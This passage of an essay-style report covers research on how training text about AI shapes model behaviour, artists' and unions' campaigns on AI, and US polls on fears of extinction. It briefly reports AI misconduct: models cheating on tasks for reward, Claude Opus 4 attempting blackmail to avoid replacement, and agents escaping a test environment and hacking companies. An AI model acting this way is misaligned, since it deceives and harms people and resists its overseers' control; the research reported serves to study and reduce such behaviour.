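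Developers first train a model to predict the next word in text from the internet and books. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any kind of document, including a story about a treacherous robot. Developers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. Some people worry that when a prompt tells the model it is an AI, the model will predict how an AI would behave based on texts in which AIs deceive people and resist being switched off. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, called this "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a March 2025 essay. People who worry about this do not consider the danger from AI a myth, and they think that writing about the danger may increase it.

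Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic had reported a related experiment in January 2025. They trained models on invented documents which said that Claude tends to cheat on tasks to obtain rewards. The documents contained no demonstrations of cheating, yet the models cheated more afterwards. Further standard training removed the worst of the cheating.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea from the beginning of training. They trained small models, each with 6.9 billion adjustable numbers, on about 550 billion word fragments, and varied only the material about AI. One model learned from ordinary text. Another learned from the same text without documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters in a bad light, which made up about 9 per cent of the pretraining data. Others learned from the ordinary text plus invented documents,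 roughly 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs in risky situations chose either a harmful action or a good one. The invented documents imitated research papers, news articles, science fiction and other kinds of writing.

Tice and colleagues then asked each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of them misaligned. A question based on *AI 2027* asks the model to design its successor, which it can make loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503, which tested whether any effect carried over to new situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. For the last column, the models had gone through the same assistant training and had instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless.

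| Material about AI in the training data | Covered questions | Held-back questions | Covered questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Material about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Harmful examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Harmful examples added only in the last tenth of training | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

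The results support the hypothesis, with complications. Removing material about AI made the models choose the misaligned answer less often. Adding harmful examples throughout training made a small difference on questions the examples covered and none on others. After assistant training, that model did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training, but they have not established this. Harmful examples added late in training had a larger, lasting effect.

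Good examples made by far the biggest difference, so developers can keep the frightening stories in the training data and add accounts of AIs that face the same temptations and choose well. This is the best reply to anyone who wants novelists to stop writing about evil machines.

The experiment cannot show how much science fiction contributes to a model's bad expectations, because the filter removed technical papers and safety researchers' warnings along with the novels. The team also tried adding uplifting stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but these helped much less than the plain documents. Stories devote many words to plot and scenery, and these rarely put the AI in situations like those in the test.

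The models were also far smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two written answers is not the same as acting. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run per mixture, so they could not measure how much the results vary by chance.

### Human characters and the laboratories' explanation

*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that it is a mistake to look only at stories about robots. The researchers further trained GPT-4.1, a finished commercial model, on 6,000 very short stories with only human characters. In 100 of the stories, a helpful person gives good advice until somebody insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice while remaining friendly. The retrained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9 per cent of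 conversations with rude users.

The researchers also trained models on stories in which a helpful character and an unhelpful one have different odd habits, such as suddenly talking about bees or crows. The models picked up the habits of the characters most like themselves, showing the helpful character's habit about 50 per cent of the time and the unhelpful character's about 10 per cent. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect than stories about humans.

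If this holds for ordinary training, the Terminator may be a fairly harmless influence, because it has almost nothing in common with a polite assistant. HAL would be a worse one, because he is courteous and competent until the crew plan to disconnect him. Whether it does hold is very uncertain, because the stories in the experiment were artificial and highly concentrated, and the effect was much weaker when the researchers mixed them with other text in a way that resembled pretraining.

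In May 2026 Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" for its model's attempts at blackmail. In tests the company reported in 2025, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company and often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reports that Anthropic's researchers thought the model had most likely learned such behaviour from science fiction. They also noticed that the model was a little more likely to attempt blackmail when the test gave it a human name such as Alex. IFLScience's *Anthropic thinks their chatbot chooses evil* reports their guess that a fictional name led the model to behave like a character in a drama.

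Anthropic's remedy was to train Claude on more fiction and on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow. The company says on its research blog that such documents can show careful thinking about principles, which training on conversations cannot. According to results quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, earlier models attempted blackmail in up to 96 per cent of tests, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

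The improvement is impressive, but it does not show that science fiction caused the problem, because good examples might correct bad behaviour whatever its origin. Another possible explanation, consistent with instrumental convergence, is that a model works out that it can't finish its task if somebody replaces it. The Next Web (2026) favours a simpler reading, in which the test resembled the opening of a familiar story and the model supplied the usual next scene. Even if this reading is right, a model that blackmailed a real engineer would do just as much harm.

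Ball's complaint about responsibility also applies here, because novelists did not choose Anthropic's training data. IFLScience reports the company's explanation alongside its agreement to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had used their books without permission.

### Science fiction as a guide

People also treat science fiction as a guide to what AI will do. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) takes its title from Arthur C. Clarke's term, in the novel *2010*, for HAL's breakdown under contradictory orders. The paper argues that today's developers create a similar contradiction by rewarding a model both for doing what users want and for being suspicious of what users want. Clarke's novel thus supplies a hypothesis that engineers can test.

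The historian Niall Ferguson gives fiction a larger role. In *Elon's Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong* (2026), he says he will take "sci-fi as our guide" in place of history because no earlier invention could replace humans altogether. He tells readers to go beyond half-remembered films and read William Gibson, Ted Chiang and above all Iain M. Banks. In July 2026, Elon Musk told *The Economist* that AI would bring such abundance that work would become as optional as gardening. Ferguson reports that Musk credited the idea to Banks's Culture novels.

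Ferguson thinks Banks was wrong, partly because of who Banks was. He says he would bet against a Scottish nationalist and socialist being the prophet of the AI age. This is the genetic fallacy again, applied to a hopeful story instead of a frightening one. His better objection is that Banks makes two very unlikely assumptions, that AI will create limitless wealth and that its priorities will match those of people. But he bases that judgment on economics and technology, then uses it to decide which novelists to trust. A reader with different views on economics could use the same method and choose Banks.

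## What artists have signed, bargained for and filmed

When artists act together on AI, they mostly demand consent, credit and pay for the use of their work. Since October 2025, some famous artists have also called for a ban on superintelligence, and in March 2026 SAG-AFTRA, the main American actors' union, endorsed a declaration that also calls for one. Their reasons vary widely, and several have little to do with extinction.

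### Two statements, a year apart

On 22 October 2024, more than 10,000 people, including musicians, actors and writers, published a one-sentence statement that called the "unlicensed use of creative works for training generative AI" a "major, unjust threat to the livelihoods" of the people who made those works, and said it "must not be permitted". Fortune (2024) names Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA, Robert Smith of The Cure, and Thom Yorke and his Radiohead bandmates among the signers. Ed Newton-Rex, a British composer, organised the statement. He had resigned from Stability AI because he disagreed with its view that such training needs no permission. The number of signers later reached the tens of thousands.

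Exactly a year later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, released its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the proposal also has "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release now carries the date 27 March 2026, but Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) confirms the October launch date.

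TheWrap's *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls to Stop AI Superintelligence Development* reports about 1,500 early signers. Besides Gordon-Levitt, an actor and director, they included the actor Stephen Fry, the musicians will.i.am, Kate Bush and Grimes, and Daniel Kwan, who co-directed *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* also names the actor and director Natasha Lyonne. The total was close to 65,000 by the end of the month and has since passed 71,000, including 5,000 people who signed through the campaign group Ekō. Anyone can sign, so the total is not a count of artists.

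Both texts are very short, but they frame their subjects differently. The training statement covers all four of Entman's framing functions in one sentence: a problem (lost livelihoods), a cause (unlicensed training), a moral judgement ("unjust") and a remedy. The superintelligence statement contains only a remedy. A note above it lists concerns, from people becoming economically obsolete to "even potential human extinction", but signatories need not share any particular one. The 2023 statement on extinction had a problem but only the beginnings of a remedy.

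It is also a little unclear what the signers want to prohibit. The note describes superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the press release (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead. A system that outperformed all humans at most tasks, but not nearly all, would be prohibited only under the second definition. Nobody has said how to measure public buy-in either. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, but someone who opposes superintelligence under any conditions could sign the same statement.

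### Fry's reason and Gordon-Levitt's

The institute published comments from some signers, and two actors among them gave very different reasons for signing. Fry wrote that superintelligence would by definition be "a power that we could neither understand nor control". This is the runaway-machine frame, and it is close to Vinge's 1993 argument.

Gordon-Levitt wrote that people want AI tools that cure diseases and strengthen national security. He asked whether AI also needs to pass for human, prey on children, get everyone addicted to "slop" and make a fortune from advertising, and said that this is what the big technology companies mean by superintelligence. In a video on X he asked why the useful tools had to be part of "one big product that does everything", and answered that such a product would make more money. He mentions safety at the end of the video, when he repeats the statement's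 two conditions, but most of it is about companies that he thinks will addict people and undermine democracy.

His definition has some basis. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg renamed Meta's AI effort Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence", which sounds more like a consumer product than a successor to humanity. Gordon-Levitt had criticised Meta's chatbots in a *New York Times* video a month earlier for the "synthetic intimacy" they offered children. But the dangers he and Fry describe need different remedies. A company could give up advertising and artificial friends and still build a machine that nobody can control, and a chatbot can harm a child without being anywhere near superintelligent, as Gordon-Levitt had pointed out.

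Gordon-Levitt's separation of tools from "one big product" is relevant to the risk of extinction. The institute's leaders also want narrow, controllable tools instead of a general system, and so do Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who reject the institute's concern with extinction. People who disagree about the danger can therefore agree about what engineers should build. But the general systems have turned out to be the ones that write software and prove theorems, so giving them up would mean losing more than his examples suggest.

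### Who signed what

Several artists have supported both causes. Kate Bush signed the training statement in December 2024 and was an early signer of the 2025 statement. Lyonne and Gordon-Levitt both signed *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google*, an open letter from film-makers opposing the two companies' attempts to loosen copyright law. In January 2026, three months after he called for a ban on superintelligence, Gordon-Levitt joined Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett in the "Stealing Isn't Innovation" campaign. A coalition of creators, unions and industry groups ran the campaign, according to TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech*.

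| | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Copyright or training campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt | Signed | Film-makers' letter; "Stealing Isn't Innovation" |
| Natasha Lyonne | Signed | Film-makers' letter |
| Kate Bush | Signed | Training statement, 2024 |

This overlap counts against a strong form of the distraction claim, in which people who take up extinction risk lose interest in present harms. Gordon-Levitt clearly remained interested in both. But three people are too few to generalize from to all artists, and the claim is mostly about the attention of the public and politicians, which lists of signers don't measure.

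It is harder to tell from the lists how signers rank their priorities. In December 2025, Kwan, Gordon-Levitt and Lyonne helped found the Creators Coalition on AI. Its stated aims were consent and pay for the use of creative work, protection for jobs, rules against deepfakes, and keeping people at the centre of the creative process. The three had signed a call to prohibit superintelligence two months earlier, but they left the subject out of the coalition's main aims. They may have thought other groups were better placed to deal with it, or they may have signed because a friend asked or because the text was short and they agreed with it.

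A signature doesn't show these differences. Signing takes a minute and a successful artist gives up very little by doing it, so someone deeply worried about extinction and someone who mildly dislikes chatbots may both sign, and readers of the list can't tell them apart. A missing name is just as uninformative, since the person may object to the text or may never have seen it.

The signers are not typical artists either. Organisers look for famous names because newspapers report them. The actors' union has about 160,000 members, so even if all 800 supporters of "Stealing Isn't Innovation" belonged to it, they would make up only half of 1 per cent. During the 2023 strikes, The Markup (2023) reported a union negotiator's figure that 87 per cent of members earned less than $26,000 a year. A star has a valuable face and voice that somebody might copy, while an actor who lives on small parts may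 be more afraid that those parts will disappear.

Artists also disagree publicly about AI. Lindsay (2026) reports in *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* that the guild called Scorsese's support for AI in film-making "a betrayal of the collaborative nature of cinema". Even the film-makers' copyright letter has signers from Moonvalley, an AI company, and Asteria, an AI film studio that Lyonne co-founded. These signers object to companies taking material without permission, and their own businesses would benefit if the law required a licence.

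### The Pro-Human Declaration

In March 2026 a coalition that met in New Orleans published a much longer text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It has 33 principles under five themes, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The principles include labels that tell people whether they are dealing with a bot, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose systems cause certain serious harms. The individual endorsers range from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, to the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists organisations including SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, several religious groups, and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems.

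The preamble starts with artists' fears. It describes a "race to replace" in which companies replace humans "as creators, counselors, caregivers and companions", then in most jobs, and finally in decision-making roles. The first theme then addresses fears of extinction. It requires an off-switch, rules out systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and repeats the 2025 prohibition on superintelligence with both of its conditions. The word "replace" applies to both fears, since a studio that uses a synthetic actor and a machine that takes over the government both replace people. The takeover would be far worse, though, and the machine would not need to resemble a person.

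SAG-AFTRA's endorsement is the clearest sign that an artists' organisation, and not only some of its famous members, supports a ban on superintelligence. But the union was endorsing a long declaration as a whole. It has an obvious interest in the labels and in denying personhood to AI. It may also care a great deal about the ban on superintelligence, or it may have accepted the ban in order to join allies.

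People who sign the declaration online may be endorsing something milder than the declaration itself. Ekō's campaign page, *Say No To Reckless AI*, shows the preamble and principles above a form headed "Sign if you agree". The text next to the form is a call for governments and companies to protect "human dignity, creativity, work and relationships" and to hold AI companies accountable. It contains no prohibition and no mention of superintelligence. A future signature total from the page would be poor evidence of support for a ban.

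The Future of Life Institute helped produce both the declaration and the 2025 statement, so their shared wording does not reflect two groups independently reaching the same conclusion. The institute also announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in states including Iowa and Michigan, and offered more than $100,000 in prizes for digital art based on its essay *Keep the Future Human*. Some art about the danger of AI therefore exists because people who already believed in the danger paid for it. The artists may be sincere, but the number of such works partly depends on how much the institute spends.

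### Online video makers and Team Human

The Team Human campaign recruited a different kind of artist. *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, announced the campaign as a public movement on 13 October 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Signers agree that AI "is moving faster than our ability to control it" and call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The centre, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction, will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

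Team Human's *#TeamHuman* sets out a more detailed plan than the earlier statements. Governments would track the specialised chips that advanced AI requires, as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. The United States, China and other large countries would slow AI development together, under an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A joint slowdown addresses the fear that a less careful rival will build advanced AI first. The plan depends on inspectors finding the chips, which are smaller than a uranium enrichment plant, though a useful number of them needs a large building and a lot of electricity.

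The campaign says it has the support of video makers with more than 300 million subscribers. Mark Rober, a former NASA engineer who makes science videos, accounts for 83 million, and the German animation studio Kurzgesagt for nearly 26 million. The total counts a person once for every channel they follow. Subscribing does not imply support for the campaign, and many followers of channels such as Preston, known for videos about the game *Minecraft*, are presumably children. The figure measures how many people the campaign might reach. The video makers take a small risk by signing, since they earn their living on YouTube, which belongs to one of the companies they want to slow down.

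Three of them give different reasons. The maker of the channel Joseph's Machines cites the AI models that escaped their test environment and hacked a company in July. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and is also concerned about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wants to fight AI-generated misinformation. A slowdown might help the environment if it meant fewer data centres, but it would do little about misinformation, because existing systems can already produce convincing falsehoods and the campaign does not propose to withdraw them.

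Like the note above the 2025 statement, the campaign's page puts extinction last. It starts with fake material on the internet and artists who must compete with copies of themselves, moves on to scams and children, and ends with pandemics, killer robots and human extinction. This order probably helps persuade readers who have seen a deepfake but find extinction hard to imagine. It also suggests that extinction is a more severe case of what is already happening. That is true if careless companies cause all these harms, but someone could completely solve the problem of deepfakes without learning how to control a superintelligence.

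| Text | What signers ask for | Creative work | Loss of control or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training statement, 2024 | No unlicensed training | The whole subject | Absent |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A conditional prohibition | Absent | Extinction comes last in the accompanying note |
| Pro-Human Declaration, 2026 | 33 principles | First example in the preamble | A ban on superintelligence and rules on shutdown |
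| Team Human, 2026 | A global slowdown by treaty | One question about artists and their copies | The reason for the campaign |

### What the unions won

A contract is better evidence of priorities than a petition, because a union has to give something up to get it. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Fortune (2023) reports that AI began as one of the guild's lesser demands and became "an existential rallying cry", partly because picket signs about streaming payments and staffing levels were dull. Reynolds (2023), in *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections*, says the writers' and actors' unions saw AI as "a potentially existential threat".

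People in Hollywood were calling AI existential for years before most of them had heard of alignment, and they meant a threat to their profession. This is easily confused with the claim that AI threatens human survival. When Quartz wrote in 2026 that AI "has not lived up to the existential fear", its evidence was that audiences dislike cheap machine-made films, which has no bearing on whether AI could kill anyone.

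The Ringer's *Hollywood's Double-Edged Reckoning With AI* (2023) stressed during the strikes that the unions were not against AI as such. The terms they won support this. Under the writers' 2023 contract, a studio may not treat AI-generated text as a writer's work or force writers to use AI, and it must tell writers if material it gives them was produced by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees. The directors' contract stated that AI is not a person and cannot take over a director's duties. The actors, who settled last, won the right to consent and be paid when a studio makes a digital replica of them. Studios must also notify the actors' union before using a wholly synthetic performer in place of a human one.

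Nobody won payment for the use of their work to train AI. The writers asked for it again in 2026, but according to Quartz the studios refused and the guild dropped the demand. The guild fought instead for its health fund, which had a deficit of about $200 million. Quartz wrote that "writers picked their fights," and AI was not among them. In 2023 writers had struck for nearly five months, partly over AI, so this was a change of priority, though the protections they already had may have made AI less urgent.

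In September 2025 a company presented Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated "actress", to talent agents in Zurich. The leaders of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Sean Astin and Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, responded that Norwood "is not a person" and that its makers had trained the software on performers' work without permission or payment, according to TheWrap. In the same message they praised a feature of OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 that let users make replicas of themselves and decide who could use them. They object to replicas made without consent but accept the technology when the actor controls it. *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the union was asking studios for a "Tilly tax", a charge for using synthetic characters. The law firm Jackson Lewis, which advises employers, expects AI to remain a central issue in future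 negotiations.

None of these contracts mentions extinction, but that is weak evidence that writers and actors do not fear it, because a union can bargain only for what an employer is able to give. Disney can promise not to scan an actor without permission, but it cannot promise that OpenAI will not build a superintelligence. Contracts can therefore show how union members rank health care against payment for AI training, but not how they rank either against the survival of humanity.

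### The unions' reply to the September warnings

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, The Verge asked Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Lionsgate and several film start-ups for their reaction to the warnings of human extinction. None of the companies replied, but SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East did. According to the extract in Labor Heritage Foundation's *WHAT WE'RE READING* (2026), entertainment unions were urging the public "to stay focused on what's already happening".

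SAG-AFTRA's emphasis here differs from that of the declaration it had endorsed six months earlier, but doesn't contradict it. A union can support a ban on superintelligence and still worry that a week of headlines about the end of the world will make its members' complaints look trivial. The union's reply is a mild version of the distraction claim, because it is about where people should direct their attention and doesn't dismiss the danger as imaginary.

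Another reason to keep the two subjects apart, according to The Verge, is that the AI tools used in film production do not seem as dangerous as the systems that alarmed Coxon. That is reasonable for software that matches an actor's lips to a new language, but the companies are harder to separate, because OpenAI made both Sora and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A studio that pays such a company helps fund its other work, so actors have a little leverage over the makers of powerful AI through the studios.

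Others in Hollywood also moved the discussion towards control. Cheng (2026), in *‘Will AI Kill Us All?’ Is the Wrong Question to Ask*, argued two days after Coxon's post that outside oversight of the companies that build AI models matters more than the debate about extinction. Most people who fear extinction want such oversight too, so he disagrees with them mainly about which argument will bring it about. In August, a group convened by Kathleen Kennedy, the producer who formerly ran Lucasfilm, had published a framework in favour of "human-controlled AI". Rushfield (2026), who took part, says in *First Look* that the group's private talks included Oscar winners, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. Both camps can use "human control" as a slogan, but a film editor may take it to mean that a person has the final say over a scene, and an alignment researcher that people can still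 switch the system off.

### *The AI Doc*

Kwan, who signed the 2025 statement, also helped produce the most prominent documentary on the subject, *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*. It premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and reached American cinemas in March. Charlie Tyrell directed it with Daniel Roher, who won an Academy Award for *Navalny*. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what kind of world his child would live in.

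He first puts the question to people who fear catastrophe, including Eliezer Yudkowsky. Alarmed, he looks for hope and finds people who expect AI to cure diseases and make everyone rich. Later he questions the heads of AI companies, among them Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. The "apocaloptimist" of the title is someone who takes both the danger and the promise seriously and thinks people can still affect the outcome.

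This order makes for a good story, because the hero goes from despair to hope and then confronts the people in charge. It also shapes the argument, because a viewer shown fear and hope as the two sides will naturally look for the truth somewhere between them, and both sides agree that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's view that both sides exaggerate falls outside that range. The executives benefit from appearing late, since by then the film has established that the future may depend on them.

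Some reviewers praised the film and others called it advertising for AI companies. The second group has a point about the effect of the film's structure, but the criticism doesn't fit the film as a whole very well. The film opens with Yudkowsky, who wants governments to close the projects that Altman and Amodei run, and an advertiser would be unlikely to choose that opening. A documentary about nuclear weapons would also have to interview the people who build them. How hard the director, Roher, presses the executives matters more, and his position as an anxious father both helps and hinders him. He can ask what most viewers would ask, whether his child will be all right, but an executive can answer sympathetically without committing to anything.

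### An apology from the machines

Visual artists have an advantage over documentary makers because they do not need anyone to explain the danger on camera. The premise of the Misalignment Museum, which Audrey Kim opened in San Francisco in March 2023, is that an AI has already killed most of humanity, later regretted it and built a memorial to its victims. A sign near the entrance displays an apology to visitors.

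One of the sculptures, *Paperclip Embrace*, shows two human figures from the chest up, holding each other. The artists made it from about 15,000 paperclips, in reference to the imaginary machine that turns everything into paperclips. The figures represent people the machine has already converted. In an essay the example can seem silly, and people argue about whether the machine would really do it, but the sculpture doesn't address that argument. Another work, by Neil Mendoza, is a joke about junk email in which tins of Spam type on small keyboards.

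For people who expect a misaligned system to be indifferent, the apology on the museum's sign is the least realistic part. A machine that could regret killing people would have something like the values its makers wanted, but too late. But the sign needs living visitors to read it, so a curator, like a film studio, needs a story in which some humans survive.

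## Surveys: who fears AI, and whether films are a cause

Most Americans now tell pollsters they worry that AI could threaten human survival, but very few count AI among the issues that matter most to them. The size of the worried majority depends on how pollsters ask the question. It is harder to tell whether films about AI contribute to this worry, partly because most people have seen at least one.

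### Asking about extinction

In five polls from October 2025 to September 2026, between 27 and 73 per cent of Americans expressed some fear that AI, or technology in general, would end humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News. YouGov's own poll, in March 2026, asked about technology in general. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll of registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The other two polls came after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The London firm Public First conducted one for *Politico*, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the other is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

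| Poll | Sample | Question, in substance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for Yahoo News, October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely is AI to destroy humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that a technology will end the human race? | 41% somewhat or very concerned |
| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely is it that humanity will go extinct because of AI? | 27% likely |
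| Public First for *Politico*, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity? | 63% at least moderate |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very concerned |

Coxon's warning cannot explain the whole spread, because the Yahoo poll found almost twice The Argument's share more than seven months earlier. Some of the difference comes from the wording, since people can be concerned about something they think unlikely. The typical researcher in the 2022 AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5 per cent, and could honestly have answered "very concerned" to Quinnipiac's question and "not likely" to The Argument's.

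The wording of a question can also lead people to report more worry. YouGov has often asked "How concerned, if at all, are you", and a commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks this probably biases the results. The wording suggests there is something to worry about, and a person who has never considered the matter may choose "somewhat" to be safe.

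In the *Politico* poll, 17 per cent of people called the destruction of humanity "almost certain". That answer is far more pessimistic than Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, which had made headlines the week before, although his estimate covered only the next decade. Only 48 per cent of the sample wanted to pause development, and at least 15 per cent saw a moderate or greater risk to the whole of humanity but did not choose a pause. Some of them may think a pause would fail or would hand the lead to China. Others probably had not thought their answers through.

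In the same poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. But in Quinnipiac's poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies. If both samples represent the same public, at least roughly a quarter of Americans distrust the industry's leaders but think their warnings are sincere.

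### Letting people choose their worries

Extinction ranks lower when people can compare it with other dangers. In YouGov's March poll, 84 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83 per cent about its effect on privacy, roughly twice the share concerned about the end of the human race. When Quinnipiac asked which of two dangers concerned people more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 55 per cent, followed by climate change and a pandemic.

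In The Argument's poll, voters who thought AI would probably make humanity extinct were hardly more likely than other voters to name it as one of their two top issues. Of all voters, 27 per cent expected extinction and 6 per cent ranked AI in their top two. Jain reports that exactly a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not rank AI that high. That leaves about 2 per cent who did both, so roughly one in thirteen of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest.

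One explanation is that telling a pollster extinction is likely has no consequences for the respondent. But people also neglect dangers they believe in when they see nothing useful to do. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post recalls a survey in which over half of young people thought climate change had doomed humanity, and points out that green parties did not surge. Many American voters also trust neither party to handle AI well (39 per cent in a September 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC).

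When people talk freely about AI, many start with work. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) spoke to a truck driver in rural Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job, and who could picture driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey in February and March, 41 per cent of employed people were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. A few weeks later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adults a list of feelings about AI, and more chose "cautious" (54 per cent) than "concerned" (47 per cent).

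### Who worries, and since when

Pollsters seldom repeat a question about AI often enough to show a trend, as Our World in Data points out. Quinnipiac repeated one in September, when 53 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. But that month's warnings were about human survival, and a person could take them seriously without expecting AI to make their daily life worse.

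According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Films are a poor explanation for this divide, because the famous ones were decades old by 2023 and both groups had presumably seen them. Party loyalty is a likelier cause, since President Trump has championed AI and dismissed the fear of extinction, but the poll does not test this explanation.

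The divide is narrower on other questions, and on some it disappears. Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, and found that political alignment had no significant effect on their overall worry. Demographic traits, including age, sex and education, together explained only 8 per cent of the differences in how much people worried. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) nevertheless reports that young adults' concern was still rising in June, with job loss a growing part of it. In March, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 7 in 10 Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic.

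### Slowing down, stopping and superintelligence

Far more people support controlling AI than believe it will cause human extinction. The AP-NORC poll is one of the better surveys because it recruits its panel by random selection instead of relying on volunteers. It surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, and 64 per cent said AI is developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The figure was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Almost as many said the same about protecting workers, so a politician who promised "human control" would appeal to people with quite different fears.

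The share of people who want AI development to stop depends on what other options a poll offers. The *Politico* poll offered a pause or continued development, and 48 per cent chose the pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted to stop building powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, while 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted slower development but not an end to it. Safety rules have more support than a pause or a slowdown. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of making companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, and 9 per cent against.

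Fewer pollsters have asked about superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute commissioned one survey just before it released its 2025 statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that 2,000 adults answered online, some through text messages and some through a panel, between 29 September and 5 October. The institute announced that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either never developed or not developed until it was proven safe and controllable. The result shows less enthusiasm for a ban than the number suggests, because few people would say they want an unsafe superhuman machine, and a campaign group chose the questions. A year later the same firm asked voters about companies building superintelligent AI, and more than half were opposed, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

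### "Scary Robots", 2019

Before ChatGPT, when most people knew AI only by reputation, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal turned their four hopes and four fears into a survey with Kate Coughlan of the BBC. *Scary Robots* reports the answers of 1,078 members of a British market-research panel, weighted to match the national population. People who had heard of AI first described it in their own words. They then read one sentence for each hope and fear, in random order, and said whether they had come across the idea and how likely they thought it was. They also rated their feelings from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concern and 8 to 10 as excitement.

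| What AI might do | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
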